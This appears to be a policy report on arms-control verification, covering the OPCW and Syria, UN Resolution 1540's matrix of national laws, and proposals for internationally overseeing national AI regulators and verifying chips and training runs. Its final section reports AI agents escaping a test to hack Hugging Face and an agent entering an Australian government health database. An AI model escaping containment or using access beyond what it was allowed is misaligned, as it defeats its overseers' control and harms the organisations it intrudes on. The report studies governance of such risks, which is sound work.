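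In this case the parties did impose a penalty, suspending some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote, in 2021. They made restoring those rights conditional on measures that the OPCW had demanded in July 2020. Assad's government fell in December 2024 without having corrected the record, and its successor began to cooperate. On the evidence so far, the change of government accomplished more than either the OPCW's help before 2021 or the penalty afterwards.

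Syria's new government at first had few means of cooperating, and told the OPCW that it had neither the money nor the expertise to eliminate what remained of the weapons programme by itself. The OPCW counted Syria's among its 192 National Authorities in July 2025, although the new government did not announce a replacement for the old authority until 26 October. On 15 January 2026 the new authority gave OPCW staff in Damascus 34 sealed boxes of documents, more than 50,000 pages in all. The staff had already collected about 6,000 documents from sites they visited in 2025.

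Access to former staff proved as important as access to documents. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the former National Authority told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. The staff of a dishonest government's authority can be excellent witnesses after that government has gone, but they are in no position to volunteer such information while it is in power.

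The OPCW advised the new authority to keep the cylinders safe where they were, and postponed its visit because the area was dangerous. When its team arrived on 27 January 2026, it found 14 large, empty storage containers and no cylinders. Officials of the authority said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day the Syrian side said that someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard. The team went there and saw parts that might have come from the cylinders. The authority opened an investigation and promised to share the results.

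The OPCW does not accuse the new government of hiding the cylinders, and poor control of the army base is a plausible explanation for their disappearance. Losing them still damaged the evidence. A National Authority needs enough influence over the armed forces to keep evidence on their bases secure, and the new government's authority did not yet have that influence after a few months of goodwill.

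By March 2026 the OPCW had visited 20 of more than 100 places that may have been part of the weapons programme, and had resolved seven of the 26 issues. Its investigators had also completed a report on an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, using documents and access provided by the new authorities. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder there, injuring 35 people.

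On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its original declaration, adding facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites that the Assad government had left out. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, regards this as confirming what the OPCW had said for years, that the old declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. On 9 July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). The decision cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

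SNHR points out that Syria had not fully met the condition set in 2021, because 19 of the 26 issues remained open. The OPCW's decision to lift the penalty is still defensible, because the penalty was a response to Assad's conduct and keeping it would have punished the people who were handing over his records. But the OPCW lifted it because it trusted a new government, before verifying that Syria's declaration was complete.

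Destruction of some of the hidden weapons has begun. At the annual conference in November, Dallafior announced that OPCW teams had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria announced on 26 November that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). Three days earlier, Deutsch had reported that a shortage of money might force the OPCW to pause this work.

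## Resolution 1540 and the recording of national laws, 2004 to 2026

Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and binds every country, whatever treaties it has signed, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention covers only chemical weapons and binds only the countries that join it. The UN Security Council created the 1540 Committee, which records national laws in a matrix, but did not create an inspectorate.

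### The Khan network

In October 2003 the ship *BBC China* was carrying parts to Libya for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Western intelligence services had been following the cargo, and the owner diverted the ship to Italy at their governments' request. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts, and middlemen in Dubai had handled the order. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, was behind the sale. His network had also supplied Iran and North Korea. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

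Nuclear safeguards did little against such a network because they track nuclear material, and the factory handled none. Malaysia belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but had no comprehensive law on such exports. Governments also feared that terrorists would obtain these weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and after the attacks of September 2001 many officials expected al-Qaeda to try something worse.

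Shortly before the seizure, in a speech to the UN in September 2003, President George W. Bush had proposed a Council resolution requiring all UN members to criminalise proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, quotes the speech, in which he also offered American help with drafting and enforcing the laws. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to give states binding orders.

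### What states must do

Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting non-state actors who try to make, obtain or use these weapons. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term covers a scientist who privately sells secrets as well as a terrorist group.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. This goes beyond the counter-terrorism treaties, which generally apply only to offenders with a terrorist purpose. The 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) points out that the resolution has no such condition. National laws must therefore cover a dealer who sells nerve agent purely for profit,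 and a country that has carried out every counter-terrorism treaty may still have gaps in its law.

Paragraph 3 covers the materials, equipment and technology that go into the weapons. States must account for these items, protect them physically, and keep them secure during production, use, storage and transport. They must police their borders against trafficking and brokering (arranging a deal between a buyer and a seller). They must also control exports and trans-shipment, where cargo changes ships on its way to another country.

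The Council asked for "appropriate effective" measures without defining either word. For example, it did not specify how export controls should work, although the Committee considers licensing an integral part of them. Governments can therefore fit their laws to their own circumstances, but outsiders have no agreed standard for calling those laws inadequate.

### The objection to lawmaking by the Council

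India, Pakistan and several other countries objected during the negotiations that the Council was legislating for the world. States normally take on obligations by negotiating and ratifying a treaty, but here fifteen governments, five of which had permanent seats and nuclear weapons, were writing general rules with no end date for all 191 UN members. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, still voted for the resolution after its sponsors revised the text.

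Supporters replied that a new treaty would take years and would bind only the states that joined, while traffickers could move to those that had not. The Council had also imposed a similar requirement in 2001, when it ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. Resolution 1540 leaves each state to legislate by its own procedures. It also provides that nothing in it changes the rights and duties of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW.

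Chatham House, a research institute in London, explains that the Council's binding decisions override states' other international obligations. Lawyers disagree about whether any court can review those decisions. Until the International Court of Justice hears such a case and proves willing to rule on the Council's decision, states apparently have to treat the resolution as valid.

The supporters were right that a rule against trafficking is only as effective as its enforcement in the least strict country, as the Khan network had just shown. But the complaint about consent persisted. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, a summary of a Council meeting in August 2025, Russia argued that the resolution must not become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs. It also said that giving the Committee functions of "control and oversight"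 would be unacceptable. Russia voted for the resolution and sits on the Committee, so it is well placed to block those functions.

### How the Committee fills in the matrix

The 1540 matrix, which the Committee has used since 2005, is a form with the same fields for every state. The rows list the resolution's requirements, such as banning the manufacture of a weapon or securing materials in transport. Most rows have separate fields for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, divided into legal framework and enforcement. An early version had 382 fields, according to the International Peace Institute (2012), a research organisation in New York. The Committee revised the form in 2013 and 2017, partly to shorten it.

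For its 2016 review, the Committee counted 332 possible measures per state under paragraphs 2 and 3. Dividing its totals by 193 states gives 78 measures on prohibitions, 98 on accounting for and protecting materials, and 156, nearly half, on borders and exports.

The Committee's Group of Experts drafts the entries, mainly from states' reports on what they have done. The experts may also use official information that a government has published or given to other international organisations. They can therefore fill in a matrix for a state that has never reported, which is not possible with the OPCW's questionnaire on national laws. Before the 2016 review, the experts updated the matrices in 2014 and 2015, a working group of the Committee examined them, and the Committee sent the drafts to the states for comment. After considering the replies, it approved the final versions and published them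 in December 2015 and April 2016.

According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, many fields can hold one of four entries:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The experts have found evidence of a relevant measure |
| ? | The law or measure cited may not be directly relevant, or the reference is incomplete |
| NA | The field does not apply, because the state has specified in a binding agreement that it has no such materials or facilities |
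| Blank | The experts have too little information to enter an X or a question mark |

The Committee insists that the matrix does not measure compliance. An X shows that the state has taken some relevant step, but the law behind it may cover only part of what the resolution requires. A blank may mean that the state has no relevant law, or that it has one but nobody has told the experts. The number of entries may therefore overstate or understate how well a state meets its obligations.

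The enforcement fields also record less than their name suggests. The review uses the term largely for civil and criminal penalties, so an X there usually means that a law sets a punishment. The matrix has no field for how many people courts have punished. The evidence is weaker still for the duty in paragraph 1. The Committee recorded in 2016 that 139 states had explicitly committed themselves not to support non-state actors, up from 129 in 2011, but a government that was secretly arming a terrorist group could make the same commitment.

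### Export licensing in Malaysia

Malaysia, where the Libyan centrifuge parts came from, adopted a Strategic Trade Act in 2010. The act requires companies to have a permit to export or trans-ship listed goods that could help someone build weapons, and it sets penalties for companies that ship them without one.

To fill in the licensing field, the experts look for a legal basis in Malaysia's report to the Committee or in the published text of the act. They enter an X under "legal framework" if they can cite the section that requires a permit, and an X under "enforcement" if they can cite the section on penalties. They make separate entries for nuclear, chemical and biological items, since a country's control list may cover one group and omit another. The draft then goes to the Malaysian government, which can correct a reference or point out an amendment.

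The experts can complete these entries without knowing how many permits Malaysia has refused, how often customs officers open containers, or whether anyone has gone to prison. The entries would be the same if the licensing office approved every application on the day it arrived. They are still worth having because they record an act that Malaysia did not have in 2003 and that its prosecutors can now use.

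By 2016 the Committee had found licensing provisions for nuclear items in 114 states, for chemical items in 112 and for biological items in 83. The first two figures had risen by more than 20 since 2011, while the third had fallen by four. Only 60 states had some form of catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter has reason to think it will go into a weapons programme. This is a serious gap because traffickers often order parts just below the specifications on a control list.

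### The comprehensive reviews

The Council has the Committee review all the matrices together every few years. The 2016 review has the most detailed published totals by weapon and by duty. By then, experts had recorded 30,632 of 64,076 possible measures, or 48%.

| Duty | Fields per state | All weapons | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit and punish | 78 | 66% | 61% | 74% | 62% |
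| Account for, secure and protect materials | 98 | 42% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| Control borders and exports | 156 | 43% | 44% | 44% | 40% |
| All | 332 | 48% | 51% | 50% | 42% |

The Committee reports an "absolute" increase of about 7% since 2011, meaning a rise in percentage points from roughly 41% of the possible measures to 48%. The average state went from 134 recorded measures to 159, an increase of 19%. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, repeats the 7% in *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) without explaining that it refers to percentage points, which makes the progress look smaller than it was.

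States have done the most on prohibitions, the easiest duty to carry out on paper. A parliament can quickly add a section to the criminal code, but export controls require a licensing office, an up-to-date list of goods and customs officers who can recognise them. African states had 48% of the possible measures on prohibitions but only 18% of those on borders and exports. For Western European and other states, the figures were 89% and 90%.

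The differences between weapon types largely follow earlier treaties. Chemical prohibitions score highest, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires most of them. For accounting for the production of nuclear materials, 179 states have an entry under legal framework, mostly because they have safeguards agreements with the IAEA. For biological materials, 52 states have an entry, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate or system of accounts.

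Resolution 1540 obliges states to ban private individuals from dealing in delivery systems for nuclear weapons, such as missiles. No nuclear treaty or counter-terrorism convention does, so these bans are a useful test of what the resolution achieved by itself. The Committee could find such a law in 40 states in 2011, seven years after the resolution was adopted, and in 41 in 2016.

The record on financing is much better. The number of states that prohibit financing nuclear weapons activities by non-state actors rose from 66 in 2008 to 158 in 2016. But most of them relied on laws against terrorist financing and money laundering, and many were following the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards in this area. The resolution probably helped, but organisations with more influence over banks were pressing for similar measures.

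Some changes in the totals reflect how the experts read and recorded laws rather than changes in the laws themselves. The number of states with laws on accounting for the production and use of biological materials fell from at least 62 in 2011 to 52 in 2016. Ten governments are unlikely to have repealed such laws, and the Committee attributes the overall drop in this area to a stricter reading of laws on biological weapons. Some of the measures counted as new in 2016 came from laws that states had adopted before 2010 but the experts had missed. The trend is therefore at best a rough guide to changes in national law, and small movements in a single field mean very little.

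The next comprehensive review came out on 29 November 2022 and covered developments since 2016. The following day, the Council extended the Committee's mandate for ten years (Security Council Report, *August 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025) and ordered two further reviews, one before December 2027 and another before the mandate ends in November 2032.

### Why some states record more than others

The Committee's figures offer limited evidence about why states act. States with low totals in 2011 gained about 12 percentage points on average by 2016, and those with high totals gained about 4. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a state with 300 entries out of 332 has little left to add.

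The Committee also notes that Africa's total rose by 10 points while the Committee was working more closely with African governments and the African Union. Eastern Europe's total also rose by 10 points, from a much higher starting point, while the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which those countries belong, was running its own programme on the resolution. Outside help may therefore explain both increases, which would fit the view, familiar from the debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention, that states mainly need help.

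Third, the Committee found that regions with less nuclear energy had fewer measures on nuclear materials. One regional group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four. A government with no reactors has an understandable reason to put off writing rules for them, but the matrix makes no allowance for this or for a country's industry, region or part in international trade.

The same excuse is weaker for border and export controls. Weapons parts can pass through a port in a country that makes none, as Khan's did in Dubai. The Committee accepts that it could judge states differently according to what they make and export, but warns that traffickers can route goods through any country. A small state with a large free port may deserve more scrutiny than a larger one with a modest chemical industry.

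### Laws on record and controls in practice

Nuclear accounting offers the clearest comparison between recorded law and practice, because the IAEA checks the accounts itself. The Committee found a legal framework for accounting for the production of nuclear materials in 179 states but enforcement measures in only 108, so for 71 states the experts had evidence of an obligation but not of a penalty. A signed agreement with the IAEA was enough for a state to receive an X, even when its national office had the weaknesses that the IAEA described in its report for 2019.

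The Committee recorded a ban on manufacturing chemical weapons in 161 states in 2016, whereas the OPCW counted 153 parties with a full prohibition of chemical weapons in 2025. States are very unlikely to have repealed their bans in the meantime. The OPCW assesses whether the prohibition is complete, while the Committee needs evidence only of a relevant measure, so an incomplete law can be included in the Committee's count but not in the OPCW's.

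The Peddling Peril Index is meant to measure more than legislation. The Institute for Science and International Security first published it in 2017, ranking some 200 countries and territories by how well they control trade in goods useful for weapons. Countries earn points for legislation and international commitments, and also for their ability to monitor trade, their measures against the financing of proliferation, and how adequately they enforce their rules. A country with excellent laws but a weak customs service can therefore have an X in every export licensing field of the matrix and still rank poorly.

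The institute can rank countries openly because it does not need anyone's consent. However, it has to infer enforcement from public information, which makes it easier to credit countries that publish their prosecutions. It also has to judge how much weight to give each criterion. The index is more useful than the matrix for assessing which export controls are likely to work, but it is an informed estimate rather than an independent measurement, such as the IAEA makes when it weighs plutonium.

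Companies can also apply controls that national law does not require. In 2016 at most 41 states had rules on transport services to prevent trafficking in weapons materials. But the delivery company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told the Committee's experts in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors everywhere. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a bulletin from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes the company's checks against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Some parcels are therefore probably checked in countries where no law requires it, though the information comes from DHL itself, and a trafficker can choose a less careful carrier.

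At a forum in Manila in March 2026, several officials who run export controls said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to measure how well a system works. They also wanted to know how early it detects risks and how thoroughly companies and agencies follow their own procedures. Someone would have to examine case files or visit licensing offices to find this out, because a questionnaire about legislation would not reveal it.

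Croatia and Poland have tried a version of this in a peer review, in which their officials examined each other's arrangements, and reported on it to the Committee in 2014. The Committee's experts also visit countries, but only by invitation, as with the IAEA's advisory missions. They visited four in the year to October 2025 to help with the voluntary plans in which governments set out what they still have to do. By then, 39 states had submitted one.

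### Preparing for the 2027 review

By October 2025, 185 states had sent the 1540 Committee at least a first report, up from 176 in April 2016. The Committee had written again that September to the other eight, which had never reported, and offered help (1540 Committee, 2025). The resolution calls on states to report, but the Committee cannot penalize those that don't.

A more common problem is that the reports are old. Of the 430 reports states had submitted by April 2016, 77% dated from 2004 to 2008, and 63 states had reported only once. Liberia's most recent report dates from 2013. The experts have increasingly had to search for official information themselves, and they may not learn of a new law for years if the country publishes little.

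By October 2025, 46 states and 20 international organisations had offered to help others carry out the resolution, so a lack of offers is not what holds back assistance. The Committee had received only five requests in the previous year. Some governments may not know what to ask for, while others may have more urgent problems or may be getting help directly from a donor instead of through the Committee.

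The experts need the Committee's permission for most of what they do, and any single member can block their proposals under its "no-objection" procedure. At the August 2025 meeting, the United States accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training courses and conferences, particularly those sponsored by Western countries. It also blamed China for the failure to agree on a programme of work for 2025, a charge China denied. Six versions of that programme had failed by the end of the year. In March 2026 the British diplomat MacNaughtan complained in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping experts from such events. Russia maintains that the experts must work under the Committee's strict direction and should not go beyond its mandate.

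The Committee agreed on a programme for 2026 at the first attempt. Britain, which drafted it, had deliberately left out subjects that might cause a dispute. The omissions allowed work to proceed, but they are a poor sign for anyone hoping the Committee will ask harder questions about enforcement.

According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), the 1540 Committee had no chair in mid-March 2026 because Council members were still negotiating over who should lead their various committees, so the United States had to present the Committee's annual report. Three of the nine posts in the Group of Experts were also vacant.

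South Korea has asked the Committee to consider whether the template for recording national laws, last revised in 2017, still reflects developments in science and technology. A new template would make the 2027 figures harder to compare with earlier ones, as the stricter reading of biological weapons laws did in 2016.

Meanwhile, the experts have started updating the matrices. The Committee invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026. Britain plans to revise its matrix completely, with several government departments taking part. Each of the six experts has about 32 countries to cover, and the Committee has to approve the results before it can complete its review by December 2027.

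## Proposals for overseeing national AI regulators, 2023 to 2026

No international body has the power to inspect AI companies or the governments that regulate them. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to provide this oversight. Under some proposals, an international body would judge the national regulators, which the IAEA declines to do. Under others, it would count chips and check training runs itself.

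### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to assess how states regulate their AI industries. National regulators would license companies, monitor them and punish offenders. The IAIO would certify states that had adopted the international standards in law and could enforce them reliably. The proposal excludes systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. It is modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how states oversee aviation safety, and the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates whether national authorities enforce their rules against money laundering.

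Trager and colleagues sketch one set of standards that a certified state might apply, based on three kinds of licence. A developer would need a licence for any model that took more than, for example, 10^24 operations to train. Before training began, the developer would have to tell the regulator about its methods, data and hardware, and either it or an outside party would evaluate the risks. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind of licence. They would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed companies, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes.

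If firms that rent out chips had to report high-risk uses, the scheme would cover obligations on use as well as training. These firms already have a contract with each customer and some idea of what the customer is doing, which a foreign inspector would not have. The threshold for licensing models has become less suitable. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the threshold as training methods improved.

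The main reason given for certifying states is to protect secrets. To judge whether an advanced system is safe, an inspector may have to learn how the company built it, and an international inspector could pass that knowledge to a rival country. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets in this way. If each government supervises its own companies, the most valuable secrets stay within the country. A national regulator can also act quickly when a company breaks the rules, and governments keep some freedom over how they meet the standards.

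Smaller countries may be unable to afford a regulator with the necessary technical skills. The IAIO would therefore monitor companies directly for any state that asked, while the state would still impose the penalties. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of a lift company. He said a notice that the owner of the house had inspected the lift would be less credible. The comparison is a good argument for outside monitoring, but it also counts against the rest of the plan, since the states with the most advanced companies would monitor those companies themselves.

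Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO judge whether a regulator enforces the law by assessing whether the national system achieves a defined set of outcomes. The Financial Action Task Force does something similar, using eleven "immediate outcomes" to assess measures against money laundering and terrorist financing. This test is more ambitious than anything in the 1540 matrix, but much of the evidence would come from the government under assessment. The proposal mentions an optional register of the location and ownership of AI chips, which the IAIO could compare with a government's account. Without such a register, the IAIO would be asking harder questions than the IAEA does, with fewer independent ways to check the answers.

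### Trade restrictions as the penalty

If a state were not certified, other states would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from that country, and could stop selling it chips and other inputs. In a stronger version of the plan, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified.

That condition addresses a familiar weakness of international agreements. Punishing a violator usually hurts the countries that do it, so each has a reason to leave the job to others. If the restrictions were already in national law, they would take effect unless a government acted to remove them. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to produce their intended effects. They admit that the stronger version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one key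 market could lead others to leave and perhaps end the whole arrangement.

The plan would also be harder to enforce than the rules it is based on. An airport can refuse to let a plane land, but a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls would have to change. The plan would probably work best for AI services that companies sell openly under their own names, and worst for products in which AI played a small or hidden part.

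### Checking chips and training directly

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check on each other if either government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. This assumes much less trust than the work of Trager and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a regulator was doing its job. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating vastly harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Their methods need the inspected side to cooperate but do not assume that it tells the truth.

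Scher and Thiergart's simplest verification method could begin almost immediately. Each country would report its data centres and the number of AI chips in each, and foreign inspectors would visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips was there. Cameras would then show whether anyone removed chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a government could hide a building among many similar ones, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, but would still have to find the millions already in use.

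Chips could instead report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 1,500 km away. The reply would carry a secret digital key to identify the chip, so a government that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building chips secure enough to prevent this would take at least two years.

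Finding the chips does not show what they are being used for, so each data centre would also keep a log of its work. Inspectors could repeat some of the logged work on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. The data centre would then have to show that its unexplained computing time was too little for a forbidden training run.

An invented example gives an idea of how strict this test would be. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 operations takes

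10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 556,000 chip-hours,

or 7.7% of the total. Inspectors who had confirmed 90% of the work could not rule out such a run. Material unaccounted for at a large plutonium plant creates the same problem. For AI the problem becomes worse if several data centres can train one model together, as Scher and Thiergart expect. Twenty data centres of this size, each with only 1% of its time unexplained, would together have enough for two runs.

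A physical restriction could replace some of this accounting. Chips must exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they run one to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips and very slow connections to chips outside it. The group could still produce text, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and access to the building for inspectors to check the cables.

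### What direct verification leaves to national regulators

Scher and Thiergart concentrate on governments because they expect states to be closely involved in the AI projects that matter most. They do not divide the work between international inspectors and national regulators, and they leave enforcement out of their study. They describe one situation in which national regulation might be enough for a while. If export controls and very strong security preserved an American lead, the US government could regulate frontier development at home without worrying that the same development would happen abroad.

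Most of the study's tools could also help a national regulator supervise companies. But MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the study warns in a footnote that some would be excessive, because companies tend to be less hostile than foreign governments and less willing to break the law. This is reasonable when the government wants the company to obey. If the government is helping the company cheat, however, the company has a state's resources behind it. The regulator would then need tools as strong as those meant for foreign rivals, though it would more likely choose not to use them.

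The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 gives national authorities more specific tasks. Police and intelligence agencies would help find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and whistleblowers. Governments would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. They would also have to ban some kinds of AI research, and the treaty's overseers would use interviews and whistleblowers to check that the bans worked. A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty, and both countries could still verify compliance independently. States that refused to join could face economic sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary member states would disrupt their development of superintelligence.

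At the speed assumed above, 16 chips, the limit under such a system, would need about four years to complete 10^24 operations. They therefore pose little threat to a limit on training, but they could run many finished models all day. MIRI acknowledges that monitoring every copy of an AI system in use is difficult, and thinks it may be possible only if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, stay secure in a few data centres. Once anyone can download a model, enforcing a rule about its use depends on national police and courts.

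### Borrowing tools from the IAEA

Other researchers have looked for parts of older arrangements that could work by themselves. *Governing Dual-Use Technologies*, a 2024 set of case studies by Akash Wasil and colleagues, compares the purpose, powers, governance and cases of non-compliance of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. Its lessons for AI include strong verification, incentives to join, a balance of power between states and effective enforcement. These lessons are sound, but they apply to almost any security treaty and give little guidance on supervising a regulator.

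Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She asked how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. Her discussion focuses on three examples.

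| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source information database | A public database of news, research papers, leaks, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Companies publish incidents, audits and the results of safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | Companies give a central authority a confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

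The IAEA's database collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts check the entries for their assigned countries. Krawec thinks independent researchers with enough money could build something similar for AI, since they would not need permission from governments or companies. Voluntary reporting would extend the system cards that AI companies already publish about their models. The hardware list comes last because it requires an international authority with the power to demand it.

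These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to start using, not how much it would reveal. The database is the easiest to build, but it would miss anything that a company or government kept private. A complete hardware list would be much more valuable to an inspector, but governments are much less likely to agree to it.

The IAEA gets its reports from states, but in Krawec's adaptation of these tools to AI, companies publish the information or send it straight to a central body. In this discussion she does not mention the state systems that occupy so much of the IAEA's attention. Direct reporting would prevent a government from altering the figures, but the central body would lose the help of officials who know the companies and can punish false statements. The one role Krawec gives governments is to threaten legislation, which she suggests may persuade companies to disclose more. Even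 a voluntary scheme would therefore depend partly on a credible national regulator.

### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Many writers doubt that the nuclear model can work for AI. Krawec cites several, including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who wrote *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. She observes that such critics usually reject the whole model because of differences in the technology, the enforceability of rules, and the role of states. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, argued similarly in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

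This objection is strong against a body that tries to track every AI model, since people can copy software but not uranium. It is weaker against counting the chips needed for a large training run. It also matters less if the international body checks only national regulators, although those regulators would then have to deal with copied models.

Enforcement is a more general problem, because a finding has no effect unless a government acts on it. In June 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council over the suspected reactor at Dair Alzour. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action. The agency also cannot force Iran to readmit its inspectors. Trager and colleagues mention the politics of the Security Council as a reason not to copy the IAEA. They add that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the states without nuclear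 weapons. An AI agreement would have to cover the most powerful countries, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto Council action against themselves.

Trade restrictions would avoid the veto, but powerful countries would still be harder to punish. A small country that lost certification would suffer badly if Europe and the United States stopped buying from it. If the United States lost certification, its customers would have to give up some of the best AI systems, and many would look for a reason to delay. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, neither leading power could easily impose sanctions on the other without serious harm to itself. The most credible penalty for cheating would probably be for the other side to resume its own AI development, which would end the agreement.

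### Would any of these plans catch a lenient regulator?

Suppose a law requires AI models to refuse to help with biological weapons, and a government allows a favoured company to sell a model without that safeguard. Suppose also that the regulator has good staff and submits its reports on time.

An IAIO would find the law, the budget and the trained officials, and might well certify the country. It would discover the problem only if its test of outcomes included evidence that the regulator had not supplied, such as the results of trying dangerous requests on the model. Direct verification of chips would also reveal nothing wrong, because the company trained its model within the limits. If a public database contained a researcher's complaint or a leaked email, someone could ask why the regulator had not responded, though a careful government could keep the affair out of the news for a long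 time.

The proposals differ largely because they address different failures. Trager and colleagues mainly want to help and press states that lack regulations or cannot enforce them, so they can treat a regulator as a partner. Scher and Thiergart expect the government itself to cheat, so they propose inspecting the hardware in person. A competent regulator overseeing a favoured company is a case between these two. An AI agreement could combine national accounts of chips with independent measurements, as INFCIRC/153 does for nuclear material. For obligations on how AI is used, it would need a check comparable to an inspector weighing nuclear material, and none of these proposals develops one in much detail.

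### What governments said in 2026

The need for an outside check on national regulators became easier to explain in 2026, when AI systems from one country caused trouble in others. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics. Australia has no authority over how the United States regulates OpenAI, so it has an interest in whether American oversight works.

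On 23 September, the day of that disclosure, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told it that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American position had hardly changed in a year. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that in September 2025 he said the United States totally rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to approach AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict.

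China took the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad support, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had helped establish in Shanghai. But China could support such a framework without consenting to inspection, and Fu also stressed each country's right to choose its own AI technology.

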